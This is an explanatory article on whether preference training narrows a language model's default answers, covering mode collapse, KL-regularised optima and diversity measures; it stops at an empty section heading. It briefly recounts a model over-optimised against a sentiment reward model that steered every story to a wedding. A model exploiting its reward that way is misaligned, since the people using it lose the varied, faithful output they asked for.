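# Does preference training make a language model's default behaviour more robust and its alternatives harder to reach?

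## What is a model's default behaviour, and what would a basin around it be?

Preference training is a stage in making a chatbot. Developers collect human judgements about which of two responses is better, then adjust a language model to produce more responses of the preferred sort. The training makes some responses far more likely than others, and the answers to an open question are often much alike. Its other effects are disputed. The favoured response may only have become more common, or it may also have become harder to dislodge, while the other responses have become hard to obtain or have disappeared. The difference matters to anyone who wants a model to write in an unusual style, and to anyone who relies on a model to stay safe when someone tampers with it.

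### From next-token probabilities to an assistant

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which the user sets. In sampling, a program draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. At temperature 1 the program uses the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures concentrate probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and higher temperatures spread it more evenly. At temperature 0, by convention, the program always takes the top token, so the same prompt always gives the same text. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities,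 so a response of 40 tokens, each with a probability of 99 per cent, will be repeated exactly about two times in three.

A base model is a language model that has only gone through pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text, mostly from the web. It continues the text it is given. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law, a convention on plant varieties and some calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with post-training, answers the same opening in two sentences that name Bush and give the dates of his two terms.

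Post-training covers everything that happens between those two models. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate chosen example responses token by token. Preference training comes next and works on whole responses. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising the language model against it. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes how this was done for the InstructGPT models. Hired labellers wrote demonstrations for prompts that customers had submitted, and ranked several outputs for each prompt in a larger set. A reward model learned from these rankings to predict which output a labeller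 would prefer. A reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO then adjusted the language model to produce responses that the reward model scored highly.

Without a constraint, such an optimiser will exploit any flaw in the reward model. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is commonly the KL divergence, which is the average, over the new model's responses, of the logarithm of each response's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the starting model. The penalty is multiplied by a weight, β, and a larger β keeps the new model closer to the starting one. The best trade-off between reward and penalty has an exact solution, which determines how strongly probability is concentrated on high-scoring responses.

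Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, with both measured against the starting model. β has the same role in DPO. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* describes a beta setting for developers, in which a higher value gives more weight to the penalty.

Two features of preference training are relevant to what happens to the other responses. First, it includes negative feedback. SFT only shows a model what to write, whereas preference training, as Lambert points out, also shows it which types of response to avoid, so it deliberately makes some responses less likely. Second, it is small compared with pretraining. OpenAI put the InstructGPT training at under 2 per cent of the compute and data of pretraining, and argued from this that the procedure mostly "unlocks"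 abilities that GPT-3 already had. This is a fair argument that the training adds few abilities, but it is weaker evidence that it removes few, since a small amount of training might be enough to suppress something that took a great deal of training to build.

A model's default behaviour is what it does when the prompt does not ask for a particular view, style or persona. Because the model assigns probabilities to responses, its default is a set of proportions of different kinds of response. A claim about the default therefore needs a set of prompts, a temperature and a rule for sorting responses into kinds, such as "refuses", "gives a hedged answer" or "picks the number 7".

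### The 2022 observations on text-davinci-002

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a blog post by the pseudonymous researcher janus, strongly influenced the idea that a default has a basin around it. janus did the work at the AI company Conjecture. The post compares davinci, the original GPT-3 base model, with text-davinci-002, which followed instructions. OpenAI sold access to both at the time. janus had noticed that text-davinci-002 was far more repetitive and called this mode collapse, a term from research on image-generating networks. It means that a model concentrates its probability on a few outputs when many would be acceptable.

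The first example was the question "are bugs real?". At temperature 1, text-davinci-002 nearly always replied that there is no one answer to this question, and it often gave single tokens a probability above 99 per cent. The base model's replies varied widely. At first, overfitting seemed the most likely explanation, since the fine-tuning data might have contained many evasive answers to controversial questions, which this one superficially resembled. janus came to doubt this after trying a prompt that was unlikely to resemble anything in the training data, a comic story in internet forum format about a lawyer hired by a chatbot. In text-davinci-002's continuations, the narrator kept leaving just as the story got going.

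The effect was easier to see with random numbers. When janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Small changes to the prompt usually didn't change text-davinci-002's top choice. Entirely different prompts often changed it, commonly to 33 or 42, and the probability of the top choice ranged from about 10 to about 70 per cent. When the prompt presented the number as the roll of a fair die, the model still favoured one number, the highest face. But when the prompt imitated a session with a Python interpreter, the model gave a fairly flat distribution, flatter than davinci's.

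janus tested whether all this amounts to a lower temperature, which the user could simply turn back up, by raising the temperature on the question about bugs. A temperature of 1.4 made little difference. At 1.9 the text soon broke down into word salad, but it followed the usual template until then. The formula for $p_i$ helps explain this. Suppose that one token has a probability of 99 per cent and a single alternative has the rest. The top token still gets about 96 per cent at temperature 1.4 and about 92 per cent at 1.9. But at 1.9, a nonsense token that was a millionth as likely as the top token becomes about 1/1,400 as likely, and a vocabulary holds tens of thousands of such tokens, so nonsense appears before the sensible alternatives do.

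Working at temperature 0, janus then changed a few words early in the standard reply and let the model continue from there. The new text ended with almost the same sentence, that it is up to each individual to decide whether bugs are real. A heavier edit, which had some people believing in bugs because they naively mistook shadows for substance, led to that last sentence word for word. After several more edits, one version concluded instead that bugs are probably real. janus called the recurring endings attractors, "states that generated trajectories reliably converge to despite perturbations to the initial state".

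The term comes from dynamical systems, where the usual illustration is a marble in a bowl. A marble released anywhere inside the rim rolls to the same spot at the bottom. That spot is the attractor, and the region inside the rim is its basin. In the experiment with the bugs, the edits correspond to pushes on the marble, and the one reply that didn't return corresponds to a marble pushed over the rim.

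Attractors can differ greatly in how many prompts lead to them. In text-davinci-002, different prompts tended to lead to different endings, and some produced no collapse. janus contrasted this with an anecdote from Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI. A team there had accidentally trained a model too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment, and every story it continued ended up at a wedding party. In at least one case, the model ended the story with a section break and began a new one about a wedding. If the account is accurate, that model had a single basin containing every prompt tried, though these were all openings from a set of fiction.

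The post is suggestive but limited evidence. It covers one model and a handful of prompts, and it shows selected examples without counting how many edits of a given size left the ending unchanged. janus reported finding no matching attractors in the base model, even at low temperature, but did not report applying the same edits to both models.

### The correction and the reply

The post was first titled "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF", but within two weeks janus reported in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. A footnote in OpenAI's January 2022 announcement had disclosed that the models on sale came from a "similar but slightly different" method, but almost everyone had missed it. OpenAI then published a description of the method, called FeedME. According to a commenter's summary on the update, it was supervised fine-tuning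 on human demonstrations and on model samples that labellers had given the top score of seven out of seven.

This does not fully rule out RLHF as the cause. Another commenter had asked which models wrote the top-scoring samples, and Jan Leike of OpenAI replied that they were a mix of previously trained models, with very few, if any, samples from base models. Some of those may have been RLHF models with the same fixed habits, in which case the fine-tuning only copied the habits, but nobody outside OpenAI could check this.

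OpenAI did later release a model trained with RLHF, text-davinci-003, and in March 2023 another post from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse* (2023), tested it on janus's prompts. The new model no longer favoured 97. Across four number prompts, the base model did not consistently have higher entropy (a measure of how evenly probability is spread) than the other models. In ten continuations of the story about the chatbot's lawyer by plain davinci, at a low temperature of 0.3, somebody left in six, three fell into endless repetition and one did neither. The ending that janus had attributed to fine-tuning was evidently already quite likely in the base model. The post proposed that the KL penalty, which ordinary fine-tuning usually lacks, might keep an RLHF model's entropy close to that of its base.

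Readers raised two good objections. The first was that davinci was the wrong base model, because OpenAI had built both later models on code-davinci-002. The post's author added that comparison and replied that little changed, except that no case remained in which the base model had starkly the lowest entropy. The second, deeper objection was that entropy over the next token can stay high while the meaning hardly varies. The wedding stories all end at a wedding, but they might differ in every word before that, and a chart of token entropy would show nothing odd. The same reader had spent hours getting poems out of these models and found text-davinci-003 by far the narrowest. The reader wrote that text-davinci-002 also gave mediocre verse by default, but that a few examples in the prompt would shift it, whereas text-davinci-003 kept producing greeting-card sentiment. This is one person's impression,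 not a measurement, but it does separate how often a model does something from how hard it is to get the model to do otherwise.

These models date from 2022 and are several generations out of date. OpenAI was already withdrawing code-davinci-002 while the argument went on. The episode supplied a vocabulary and some good questions, but it cannot settle what preference training does to a current model.

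In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) later compared an open base model, Llama 3.1, with four post-trained versions of that same model: one with SFT only, one with SFT then DPO, one with the full Tülu 3 recipe, and Meta's own Instruct model. They asked each for a random integer from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers. All the post-trained versions favoured 7, the Instruct model most strongly and the SFT version least. The base model also gave 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin, so post-training seems to have enlarged an existing bias. This ranking fits poorly with the Conjecture reply, in which the fine-tuned model had collapsed and the RLHF model had not.

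West and Potts also repeated the temperature test on the models with 8 billion parameters. They raised the temperature of each post-trained model, as far as 3.0, until its entropy at least matched that of the base model. The numbers were still less evenly spread than the base model's, because the added randomness mostly produced invalid answers. Asking for ten numbers in a row worked better. It brought every model closer to an even spread, and among the models with 70 billion parameters, three of the four post-trained versions were more even than the base. However, they achieved this by avoiding repeats. The most common number of repeats in every post-trained version was zero, whereas a truly random run of ten most often contains three, as the base model's runs did.

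### Four claims that people run together

Talk of a model being "stuck" in its default can mean any of the following:

1. The default has become more frequent.
2. The default survives larger disturbances than before.
3. The alternatives cost more to obtain.
4. The alternatives are gone.

None of these implies the next, as an ordinary habit shows. A woman walks to work along either the high street or the canal. Last year she took the high street six mornings in ten, and this year she takes it 99 mornings in a hundred. The habit is more frequent, but it is no sturdier, because the same minor roadworks still send her round by the canal. Suppose instead that she now keeps to the high street through roadworks, rain and market day. The habit is sturdier, but the canal route is no harder to reach, because she still takes it as readily as before when a friend messages asking to meet there. If the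 message no longer works and the friend has to come to her door and walk with her, the canal route has become harder to reach, but she still knows the way. The route would be gone only if she had forgotten it and had to learn it like a newcomer.

The observations on text-davinci-002 clearly support the first of these claims. The edited openings are some evidence for the second, though the lack of a matching test on the base model weakens it. For the third, the results depend on the task. The imitation Python session was an easy way to escape the default for random numbers, but finding an edit that worked for the question about bugs took several attempts. On the fourth, janus found that most of the tokens ranked just below the top one were still sensible words, with probabilities close to zero. This suggests that the alternatives were suppressed rather than lost, at least at the level of single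 words.

Two definitions keep the second and third claims apart. Fix a kind of disturbance $D$, a way to measure the size of each disturbance $\delta$ in it, and a rate $\tau$ at which a behaviour has to appear in order to count. The basin of a behaviour $b$ is the set of disturbances that leave it in place:

$$B_\tau(b) = \{\delta \in D : P(b \mid \text{model after } \delta) \ge \tau\}$$

The accessibility of an alternative $a$ is how little it takes to obtain it. Its cost is the size of the smallest disturbance that does the job:

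$$C_\tau(a) = \min\{\lVert\delta\rVert : \delta \in D,\ P(a \mid \text{model after } \delta) \ge \tau\}$$

The less it takes to reach an alternative, the more accessible it is. The basin around a default can be narrow even when the alternatives are very hard to reach, because leaving the basin does not take the model to any particular alternative. At temperature 1.9, for example, text-davinci-002 left its template but produced gibberish.

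### Kinds of disturbance

Both definitions start from a choice of $D$. Researchers use five main kinds.

| Disturbance | What the tester changes | How to state its size |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The temperature, or the number of responses drawn | Degrees of temperature; number of draws |
| Prompt | The instruction, the examples, or the opening words of the reply | Number of words edited; length and explicitness of the instruction |
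| Activations | The numbers that pass between the network's layers as it reads a text | Length of the added vector, relative to typical activations |
| Weights | The stored parameters, by adding random noise | Size of the noise, relative to the weights |
| Further training | The stored parameters, by training on new examples | Number of examples or training steps |

The sizes of these disturbances have no common unit, so we can't compare a temperature of 1.9 with a ten-word edit. Calling a default "robust" therefore has no definite meaning unless we specify the disturbance.

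A basin in one row is also not necessarily a basin in another. The first two rows already differ for random numbers, where changing the prompt achieved what no temperature could. Temperature rescales the final scores without changing their order. A new prompt changes what the network computes, so a token that was far down the list can move to the top.

The last two rows both describe changes to the weights, but noise moves them in a random direction, whereas training on new examples moves them in a direction that makes those examples more likely. A network has billions of weights, so a random change is unlikely to line up with the few directions that matter for a given behaviour. A default might therefore survive a large amount of noise but change after a little training that moves the weights much less.

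## Why would preference training concentrate a model's answers?

The Conjecture post on text-davinci-003 suggested that the KL penalty might keep an RLHF model's answers about as varied as those of its base model. We can calculate how much of that variety the penalty would preserve if training worked perfectly. The amount depends on β, and it is very small at the values developers commonly use.

### The best trade-off between reward and penalty

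Fix one prompt. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the probability that the starting model gives response $y$, let $\pi(y)$ be the probability under the model in training, and let $r(y)$ be the reward. RLHF looks for the $\pi$ that maximises the average reward minus the weighted penalty:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

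With no penalty, the best $\pi$ would give the top-scoring response every time, even if raters preferred it by only 51 to 49, as Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out. With the penalty, the optimum is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Each response keeps its starting probability as a factor, and training multiplies that by an amount that grows exponentially with the reward.

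*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) outlines a short proof. Take the logarithm of the formula and solve for the reward, which gives $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$. Put this into $J$. The terms in $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel, leaving

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So $J$ is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, and any other model falls short by β times its divergence from $\pi^*$. RLHF therefore pulls a model towards one target distribution, and DPO has the same target.

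The ratio of two responses is easier to work with than the formula itself, because $Z$ drops out:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} \cdot \exp\left(\frac{r(a) - r(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

### From raters' votes to the model's odds

Rewards have no natural unit, so a β of 0.1 means little until something fixes the scale. In RLHF, the Bradley-Terry model does this. It is the usual assumption about how raters choose, and it sets the probability that a rater prefers $a$ to $b$ at

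$$p = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}$$

The odds in favour of $a$ are then $p/(1-p) = e^{r(a)-r(b)}$. A reward model that fits the votes perfectly will have exactly this gap between the two rewards, so we can replace the rewards in the ratio with votes:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} \cdot \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves that, for two answers, training raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β.

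Suppose that a model gives each of two answers 50 per cent of the time before preference training, and that 60 per cent of raters prefer the first. The raters' odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. With β at 0.1, the model's odds after training are 1.5 to the power 10, or about 58 to 1. The second answer falls to about 1.7 per cent of responses, although 40 per cent of raters preferred it. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, and the effect is weakest at 0.1. At 0.01 the exponent is 100, and the second answer appears about once in 4 × 10¹⁷ responses.

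The starting probabilities matter as well. The table keeps the raters at 60 to 40 and varies β and the starting point.

| β | Second answer, if it starts at 50% | Second answer, if it starts at 1% | First answer, if it starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.67% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.45% | 2.2% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 0.018% | 37% |
| 0.05 | 0.03% | 0.0003% | 97% |

The model's answers match the raters' votes in only one cell, where β is 1 and the starting model gives both answers equally often. In the last column, the starting model hardly ever gives the raters' favourite answer. Training with a β of 0.1 makes that answer much more common, but still less common than the one most raters liked less. With a β of 0.05, it becomes the dominant answer. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that the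 two answers end up equally likely when β equals the reward gap divided by the logarithm of the starting odds, which is about 0.088 here. The higher-scoring answer becomes the more likely one only when β is below that value. A weak penalty can therefore overturn a habit of the starting model, but it usually replaces it with another that is just as narrow.

Adding more options doesn't weaken the effect. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55 per cent choose a higher minimum wage and the other three options get 20, 15 and 10 per cent. If the starting model favours none of the four, training with a β of 0.1 gives the higher minimum wage a probability of 99.996 per cent.

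Whether this is a fault depends on why the raters disagree. In HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, raters disagree on about 37 per cent of comparisons, and Slocum and colleagues accept that much of this may be random error. If so, the exponent is useful because, like a majority vote, it reduces the effect of noisy judgements. But it also applies to real disagreements and to matters nobody feels strongly about. If raters prefer one of two synonyms 55 per cent of the time, a β of 0.1 makes the model use that word 88 per cent of the time, and a β of 0.01 makes it almost never use the other.

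SFT has no such exponent. Its optimum reproduces the proportions in the examples, so after 60 demonstrations of one answer and 40 of another, the optimal model gives the first answer 60% of the time and the second 40%. Lambert describes the difference in terms of the direction of the KL divergence. SFT penalises a model for missing any part of its target, which tends to spread the probability out. This keeps the model's answers varied only if the examples are varied. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) note in *What Is Lost in Post-Training* that with a single example response for each prompt, the optimum is to give that response with certainty. SFT can therefore also produce a narrow default, but it does so by copying narrow data rather than by amplifying a small majority.

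### Collapse as the intended result

GX-Chen and colleagues find that, under common settings, the target distribution is itself concentrated, so even a perfect optimiser with unlimited computing power would produce concentrated answers. In that case, better optimisation makes mode collapse more complete. Researchers have often attributed the collapse instead to problems in training, such as too little exploration by the model.

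A difference in rewards can concentrate the target when β is small. If two responses start out equally likely, a reward gap of 0.1 and a β of 0.001 make the better one more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. GX-Chen and colleagues call that β commonly used, but their examples include both preference training and training on maths, where the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

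The other route involves no difference in rewards. If $r(a) = r(b)$, the exponential factor is 1 for any β, so the ratio does not change. A starting model that gives one of two such answers 15 times as often as the other still does so at the optimum. Lowering β loosens the model's tie to its starting behaviour, but it does not make the rarer answer more common relative to the other.

Under this second result, training preserves a bias without deepening it. When someone asks for a random integer, every number in the range is equally good, so if the theory holds, post-training should apparently have left the base model's preference for 7 unchanged. West and Potts found that it grew. Perhaps the rewards were not equal, for example because raters prefer familiar text, or perhaps training did not reach the optimum.

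An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues points to the second possibility. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. They repeated this with several values of β and several random seeds. With ordinary KL-regularised training, all runs but one ended up producing a single number. Most settled on 1, which the base model already favoured. A large lead of 1 over 2 is consistent with the formula if the base model started with a large lead. But the runs that settled on 2 are not, since equal rewards can't reverse the starting order, so something in the training process must have caused them to favour 2.

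Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a mechanism. They follow the probabilities during training and show that, in an idealised model without a KL penalty, the log-ratio of two answers changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

where $a_i$ is the advantage of answer $i$, meaning its reward minus the current average reward. Take two correct answers with a reward of 1, one at 40 per cent and one at 20 per cent, and let the remaining 40 per cent be wrong answers with a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.6, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.4. But the common one gets a push of 0.16 and the rare one a push of only 0.08, simply because the model produces it more often. The lead widens, and that widens the difference between the pushes.

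Collapse is not inevitable in RLHF as developers practise it, although Sinha and colleagues conclude that it is. The drift slows as the wrong answers disappear, because the average reward then approaches 1 and the advantages approach zero. A KL penalty also pulls the ratio back towards its starting value, but the pull is weak when β is small, and a run of ordinary length may well end before the penalty has much effect.

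A third explanation is the direction of the divergence that RLHF minimises. This divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, known as the reverse KL, is an average over the model's own responses. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, argue that it is "mode-seeking", meaning that it leads the model to concentrate on some high-probability regions of the target and neglect others. On this account, the model's answers can be narrow even when the target is varied. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that mode-seeking is a property of models too simple to match their target. A single bell curve fitted to a distribution with two humps can match only one of them, but in their simulations a flexible distribution recovered both humps with either direction of the divergence. They are right about the optimum, but their argument doesn't rule out mode-seeking before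 training reaches it.

### What the starting model contributes

Xiao and colleagues use the name preference collapse for the extreme case in which a minority's preferences have virtually no effect on the trained model. They focus on the starting model as a cause, which operates even when β is 1 and the reward model represents the raters perfectly. The exponent is then 1, so the formula doesn't amplify the votes, but it still multiplies them by the starting odds. In the first row of the table, an answer that 40 per cent of raters prefer ends up at 0.67 per cent because it started at 1 per cent. An answer that starts at zero stays at zero, whatever the raters think of it.

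Xiao and colleagues drew two responses to each prompt in a dataset from two starting models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and compared the probabilities of the two responses. For most prompts, one response had nearly all of the pair's combined probability. The reward model's preferences between the same responses were much more evenly spread. Xiao and colleagues are unsure of the cause but suspect length, since every extra token makes an exact text less likely. Adding 20 tokens with an average probability of 50 per cent each makes a response about a million times less likely.

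This finding concerns exact texts, which limits what it implies about opinions. A long defence of some view may be a million times less likely than a short one, but there are also vastly more long defences. To get the probability of a whole kind of answer $K$, add up the formula over all the texts that belong to it:

$$\pi^*(K) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(K) \cdot \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[ e^{r(y)/\beta} \mid y \in K \right]$$

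The total probability the model gives a kind of answer before preference training is what matters, and it can be large even when each text of that kind is extremely improbable. So even if one sampled text is far more probable than another, that does not by itself show that a viewpoint is about to disappear.

The last factor is an average of exponentials, so the highest-scoring texts dominate it. Suppose β is 0.1 and that when the starting model argues for view A, it does so badly 99 times in 100, with a reward of 0, and very well once, with a reward of 1. It always argues for view B passably, with a reward of 0.5. The average reward for A is a fiftieth of that for B, but the multiplier is about 221 for A and 148 for B, so training makes A more common relative to B. Good arguments, which were 1 in 100 of the responses for A before training, now make up more than 99 per cent of them. A model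 can therefore still express both views after training but argue for each in only a few ways.

### Why no answer reaches zero

The formula that predicts collapse also implies that, at the optimum, the trained model can still give every answer that the starting model could. A language model turns scores into probabilities with exponentials, so every token, and therefore every response, has a probability above zero. Multiplying that probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ gives another positive number, provided that the reward is finite and β is above zero. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, use regularisation of this sort, a KL penalty together with an entropy bonus, to guard against mode collapse in a model that they train to write subtly flawed reasoning steps.

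The argument is sound, and it can be made quantitative. If the best available response beats $y$ by a reward of Δ, then

$$\pi^*(y) \ge \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{-\Delta/\beta}$$

because $Z$ can't be larger than the exponential factor of the best response. With Δ at 1 and β at 0.1, an answer keeps at least one part in 22,000 of its starting probability. With β at 0.01, the guarantee is one part in about 10⁴³.

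So both sides are right about the mathematics. The optimum removes no answer, but there is no useful upper limit on the number of samples needed to draw a disfavoured one. In the 60/40 example with a β of 0.01, the second answer has a probability of about one in 4 × 10¹⁷. A machine that drew a billion responses a second would need about 13 years, on average, to see it once. The answer is practically out of reach for somebody who can only draw samples. Somebody who can rewrite the prompt or train the model further may still be able to reach it, because both change the distribution and can make the answer more likely.

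### Where real training departs from the formula

The derivation assumes plentiful votes, an accurate reward model and an optimiser that finds the optimum, and all three assumptions fail in practice.

First, one rater's choice between two responses can't show that raters as a whole would split 60/40. The chosen response has 100 per cent of the observed votes, and the Bradley-Terry model fits this best with an infinite gap between the rewards. With that gap, the losing response gets zero probability whatever the value of β. A reward model avoids this extreme because it has to fit many thousands of pairs with one set of weights, and because developers stop its training early, as Xiao and colleagues did.

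Errors in the reward model are amplified by the same exponential when β is small. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 60/40 split between raters corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.405. If the reward model underrates the raters' favourite by 0.5, the gap changes sign, and at a β of 0.1 the favourite's probability is 28 per cent instead of 98. A narrow default can therefore form around an answer that most raters would have rejected. Errors of this size matter much less when β is 1.

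DPO has a problem of its own. For each pair, it adjusts the model to reduce the loss

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(b)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\right)$$

where $a$ is the preferred response, $b$ is the rejected one, and σ is the function that converts log-odds into a probability. Only the difference between the two terms matters. Suppose that both responses start at 10 per cent, and that training takes the preferred one down to 5 per cent and the rejected one down to 0.5 per cent. The odds between them have improved from 1 to 10, so the loss has gone down, yet the model now gives the preferred response half as often as before. Another 14.5 percentage points of probability have moved to responses that no rater compared. Razin and colleagues (2025) call this likelihood displacement. It is a particular risk when the two responses are nearly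 the same text, since an update that lowers one of them will tend to lower the other. With votes on every possible pair, the loss would determine where the displaced probability goes. With a finite set of pairs, it doesn't, and the new default may be something that the developers never looked at.

Even the KL penalty may not work as its formula suggests. Nobody can add up the KL divergence over every possible response, so training programs estimate it from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that the way a program uses the estimate can change what it optimises. The simplest estimate is the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities. If the program subtracts this from the reward, the updates are correct on average. If it puts the log-ratio directly into the loss, its average push on the weights is zero, so the penalty has no systematic effect at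 any β. GRPO, a popular algorithm for training models to reason, puts a different estimate into the loss. This also gives a biased push, though training stayed stable in the paper's tests, which used maths problems with checkable answers. RLHF with PPO traditionally subtracts the penalty from the reward, so the formula probably describes that method better.

Finally, training usually stops well short of the optimum, which tends to reduce the collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts from real conversations, using scores from a reward model. On a test of creative questions, the base model gave an average of 4.01 distinct kinds of answer, compared with 3.96 after training with GRPO and 3.88 after training with RLOO, another reinforcement learning algorithm. The standard errors were about 0.25, so these differences could easily be chance. A diversity measure based on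 similarity of meaning fell from 0.220 to about 0.193, while the variety of word sequences rose. These changes are far smaller than odds of 10⁴³ to 1 would suggest, so the formula is a poor guide to how far a given model has moved, even though it gives the direction in which training pulls.

### Other prompts and the weights themselves

The formula does not include the network's weights, and many different settings of those weights could produce the same probabilities for a prompt. Two models could both give the same answer 98 per cent of the time, yet a little random noise in the weights might upset that default in one model, while the default in the other would survive much more. The theory therefore can't be used to predict the size of the basin under noise.

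A perfectly trained model could have an extremely narrow default and still be fully steerable by instructions. Adding "argue for the other side" makes a new prompt, with its own starting probabilities and rewards. If raters reward the model for following that instruction, the optimum for the new prompt is to follow it, however concentrated the model's answers to the original prompt have become.

Training on some prompts also changes a model's answers to others, because all prompts share the same weights. Treating every prompt as a separate problem leaves out this effect. Dierking and colleagues trained models on everyday dilemmas with two possible actions, one for each end of a cultural value such as individualism against collectivism, and always favoured the same end. They excluded all questions about work and family from the training, but the default moved towards the favoured end about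 as strongly on those two topics as on the others. It also moved when the models answered in their own words, although the training used only multiple-choice questions.

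## How is the variety of a model's answers measured?

Researchers measure how far preference training has moved a model's answers by using either the model's probabilities or a sample of its text. These measures can give conflicting results for the same model, often because answers in very different words have the same meaning.

### Effective numbers

Suppose that a question has four kinds of answer. An even model gives each kind 25 per cent of the time. A lopsided model gives one kind 97 per cent of the time and the others 1 per cent each. Both models have four kinds of answer, but nearly everyone who asks the lopsided model will get the same one. Entropy puts a number on the difference:

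$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of answer $i$. The exponential, $e^H$, is easier to interpret than $H$ because it is the number of equally likely answers that would have the same entropy. Statisticians call it an effective number. It is 4 for the even model and about 1.2 for the lopsided model, where $H$ is about 0.17.

Entropy is only one way of weighting the rare answers. Ecologists count species with a whole family of effective numbers, which differ in their order $q$:

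$$N_q = \left(\sum_i p_i^q\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

Rare answers count more at lower orders $q$. The even model's effective number is 4 at every order, but the lopsided model's depends heavily on $q$.

| Order | What it amounts to | Lopsided model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plain count of answers | 4 |
| 0.5 | Rare answers count for more | 1.65 |
| 1 (as a limit) | Exponential of the entropy | 1.18 |
| 2 | One divided by the chance that two answers match | 1.06 |
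| Infinite | One divided by the largest probability | 1.03 |

The choice of order matters when asking whether the alternatives have become rare or have disappeared. If the three rare answers each fell from 1 per cent to zero, the number of order 2 would fall from 1.06 to 1, a change few experiments could detect, while the number of order 0 would fall from 4 to 1. But the number of order 0 is the hardest to estimate from samples, since sixteen draws from the lopsided model will all give the common answer about 61 per cent of the time.

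### Choices between tokens

With access to a model's probabilities, a researcher can compute the entropy of each next token without sorting answers into kinds. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, average this entropy over a whole response and take the exponential, which they call the branching factor:

$$B = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N} H(Y_{1:N})\right)$$

$N$ is the length of the response in tokens and $H(Y_{1:N})$ is the entropy of the whole response. $B$ is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at an average step. Yang and colleagues estimate $B$ from 50 sampled responses to each prompt. For short responses, they add up the entropy at every step. For long ones, they use the average of $-\ln p$ over the tokens the model produced, which takes much less computation and approaches the same value as the text gets longer.

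The branching factor gives every token the same weight, whether or not it affects the meaning. A model that opens with "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and then always continues each answer with its own fixed 99 tokens, has a branching factor of $2^{1/100}$, or about 1.007, although it argues both sides equally often. A model that always argues for "yes", but picks freely between two synonyms at 50 of its 100 tokens, has a branching factor of 1.41 and so counts as much more varied. Even a small branching factor can correspond to many possible texts. A value of 1.2 over 100 tokens is equivalent to about 83 million equally likely responses.

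### Wording and meaning

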